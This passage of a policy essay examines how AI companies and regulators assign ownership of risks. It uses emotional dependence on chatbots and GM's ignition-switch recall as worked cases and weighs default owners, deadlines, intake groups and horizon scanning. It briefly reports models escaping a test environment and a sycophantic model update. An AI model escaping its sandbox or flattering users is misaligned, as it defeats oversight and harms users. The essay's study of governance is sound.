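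A company can meet this commitment by making the executives who run research or product development responsible for the systemic risks their work creates. Those executives then pass parts of that responsibility to the managers below them. A different executive, who doesn't run those activities, supports and monitors them.

American state laws are less specific. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes a description of their internal governance, but it doesn't require an owner for each risk, and it covers only catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made companies name senior staff responsible for complying with their own safety rules, but lawmakers later rewrote much of the act to resemble California's.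 Even the earlier version wouldn't have made anyone responsible for a risk that a company's rules left out.

The companies' frameworks differ in whom they put in charge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, one employee whose job is to make sure the company designs and carries out the policy well. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff advises on severe risks, executives make the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied on internal councils to approve the response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability.

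One person is easier to hold accountable than a council, as GM's committees show. But a council may know more, and one officer can't personally manage every severe risk at a large company.

These frameworks focus on a short list of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and the lists differ between companies. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its framework and left it to other policies, including the Model Spec. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. The two categories aren't identical, but a researcher worried that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale would then have found a formal process for that risk at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

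### Following one risk through the rules

Suppose a support worker at a company that has signed the EU Code notices some users withdrawing from friends and family because they have become so attached to a chatbot. We can check whether this risk would get an owner, first under the Code and then under OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Emotional dependence isn't on the list, and it doesn't necessarily count as harmful manipulation either. The Code defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and a chatbot can make someone dependent without any strategy.

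But the Code also asks companies to look for other systemic risks, and gives public mental health as an example of what to think about. In that search, they should consider what they learn from monitoring their models after release and from incidents involving similar models. The search is the best chance for the support worker's observation to get onto a list.

The company must then decide whether the risk is systemic. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most capable models. An executive could argue that people also become attached to much simpler chatbots, so dependence doesn't qualify. If the company accepts this argument, the Code's ownership rules no longer apply to the risk. Otherwise, the executive responsible for the model becomes the risk's owner.

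OpenAI's framework has stricter criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dependence develops slowly and people can recover from it, so it would probably fail at least one of these criteria.

| Stage | Does the risk have an owner? | How it could fall out |
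|---|---|---|
| The support worker reports it | No | Nobody has to reply |
| The company looks for risks under the EU Code | No | Staff assess the four named risks and give the rest little thought |
| The company decides whether it is systemic | No | Simpler chatbots have the same effect |
| The company allocates responsibility under the Code | Yes, an executive and the managers below | The executive has more urgent risks to manage |
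| OpenAI's framework | No | The harm is too slow or too small |
| OpenAI's review of behaviour before launch | Possibly | No test covers it and no tester mentions it |

The last stage exists because of the sycophancy episode. In October 2025, about six months after it withdrew the update, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The risk got a test only after harm to users had attracted public attention. It still needs an owner to decide what to do when a model fails the test.

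Short risk lists are useful because a company that treated every complaint as a potential catastrophe would have little time to address threats such as biological weapons. But a risk that doesn't qualify for one list isn't automatically assigned to anyone else. A company could fix this by requiring whoever rejects a risk to name the person who will receive it.

### Four ways to give a risk an owner

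A **default owner** must take on any risk that nobody else has accepted, until they can persuade or order someone else to take it. GM did something similar after the recall by creating the post of vice-president of global vehicle safety. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told the House that the vice-president would have whatever resources the job needed, and that 35 additional investigators were already helping GM find and deal with safety problems much more quickly.

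GM announced 29 recalls between January and 21 May that year, covering about 15.4 million vehicles. But Congress, prosecutors and the press were watching the company, so it isn't clear that the new post led to the recalls.

Anthropic adopted the same principle after its incidents, when it said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible rule for work that two companies share, because it is much better for both to try to fix a hazard than for neither to. Anthropic then asked its partners to confirm that test environments were isolated, state which systems were off limits and monitor tests as they ran. It would help to know who at Anthropic has to confirm that a partner has taken these steps.

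A deadline could require a company to name an owner within, say, five working days of a report. GM's history suggests that companies may miss such a deadline, or that it may start too late. American carmakers already had five working days to tell the regulator about a safety defect, and GM admitted missing this deadline and agreed to pay a $35 million penalty. Those five days start only when the company determines that a defect affects safety, so the deadline doesn't help if engineers have classified the defect as an inconvenience. A deadline for finding an owner should therefore start when the risk is reported.

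Deadlines can also encourage people to close reports instead of solving problems. GM opened and closed its June 2005 investigation into stalling in five days, so slowness wasn't the problem at that stage. A deadline for naming the owner would therefore be better than one for closing the case.

A stricter approach is to stop the work until someone has dealt with the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its model training environments for about a month and asked their owners to test and fix them. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and none of these could return until someone had fixed it. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed a warning as a false alarm and left a flawed environment in use. But unlike a deadline alone, the freeze at least gave the owners time to do the work.

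**A standing intake group** meets regularly to receive concerns that don't fit anywhere else and decide where they should go. NASA's aviation reporting system does this for a whole industry, and has sent thousands of alerts to organisations that can act on them. But GM's cross-vehicle committee, which brought together engineers from different areas, failed to see that the ignition switch affected the airbags. The group needs members who know how the parts interact, and a rule that each concern is assigned to one member before the meeting ends.

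*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI in safety-critical systems, reports a related proposal by Thompson to create additional oversight bodies and give different organisations conflicting responsibilities. An intake group could follow the second part by separating the job of deciding whether a risk is serious from the job of paying for the fix, since the same person often had both at GM.

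**Horizon scanning** means looking for risks before they cause harm, for example by following research and other companies' accidents. Anthropic's review of its tests is good evidence that following other companies' accidents can work. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. This prompted Anthropic to start looking for similar cases on 23 July, and it had found three by the next day. It missed a fourth, which came to light in August when staff were gathering records for an outside review.

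Scanning produces a list of risks, but someone still has to act on it. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance when the company released the sycophantic update, but their work had no effect on the launch.

A default owner seems the best of the four arrangements to start with. Intake groups and scanning teams need somewhere to send a risk that nobody else will take, and somebody has to enforce a deadline. None of the evidence compares similar companies with and without these arrangements, so this ranking is based on a judgement about where the cases went wrong.

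### Does naming an owner let everyone else stop looking?

If a company announces that one person owns the risk of emotional dependence, other staff may decide they no longer need to think about it. Having a safety department can have the same effect. This would be a serious loss, because people in different jobs come across different signs of trouble.

GM's switch shows how badly things can go when one person controls a component. The engineer who approved the substandard switch also authorised an improved version in 2006 but did not change its part number, so investigators could not understand why newer cars had far fewer accidents than older ones with what seemed to be the same switch. When safety engineers asked him, he said he had never changed it. The change came to light only after an expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and compared them. The engineer wasn't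 fully a risk owner, since nobody had made him responsible for the danger to drivers, but others relied on his word much as they would on a risk owner's.

Whether an owner is worth having depends on how much attention the company loses and how much action it gains. Suppose five people each have a 30% chance of noticing a new hazard. Together they have an 83% chance, but without an owner the company acts on only 40% of what they notice. It therefore deals with

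0.83 × 0.40 ≈ 33% of hazards

Now suppose one of the five becomes the owner and looks harder, with a 60% chance of noticing each hazard, while the other four look less and each one's chance halves to 15%. The chance that at least one of them notices a hazard falls slightly, to 79%. If the company now acts on 80% of the hazards they notice, it deals with 63% of all hazards. Even if the other four stopped looking completely, it would deal with 48%.

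The objection is stronger at a company that already acts on most of what its staff report. If this company had been acting on 80% of reports, it would have dealt with 67% of hazards without naming an owner, and naming one would have made things slightly worse. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that owners are most useful where reports tend to be ignored.

A company can reduce the drawbacks of naming an owner by making clear what the owner's colleagues still have to do. The owner decides what happens to the risk, but everyone else still has to report signs of it. Someone other than the owner should also check the evidence before the company closes a report. At GM, such a check could have meant taking two switches apart in 2007, when staff first noticed that the Cobalt's airbags weren't inflating.
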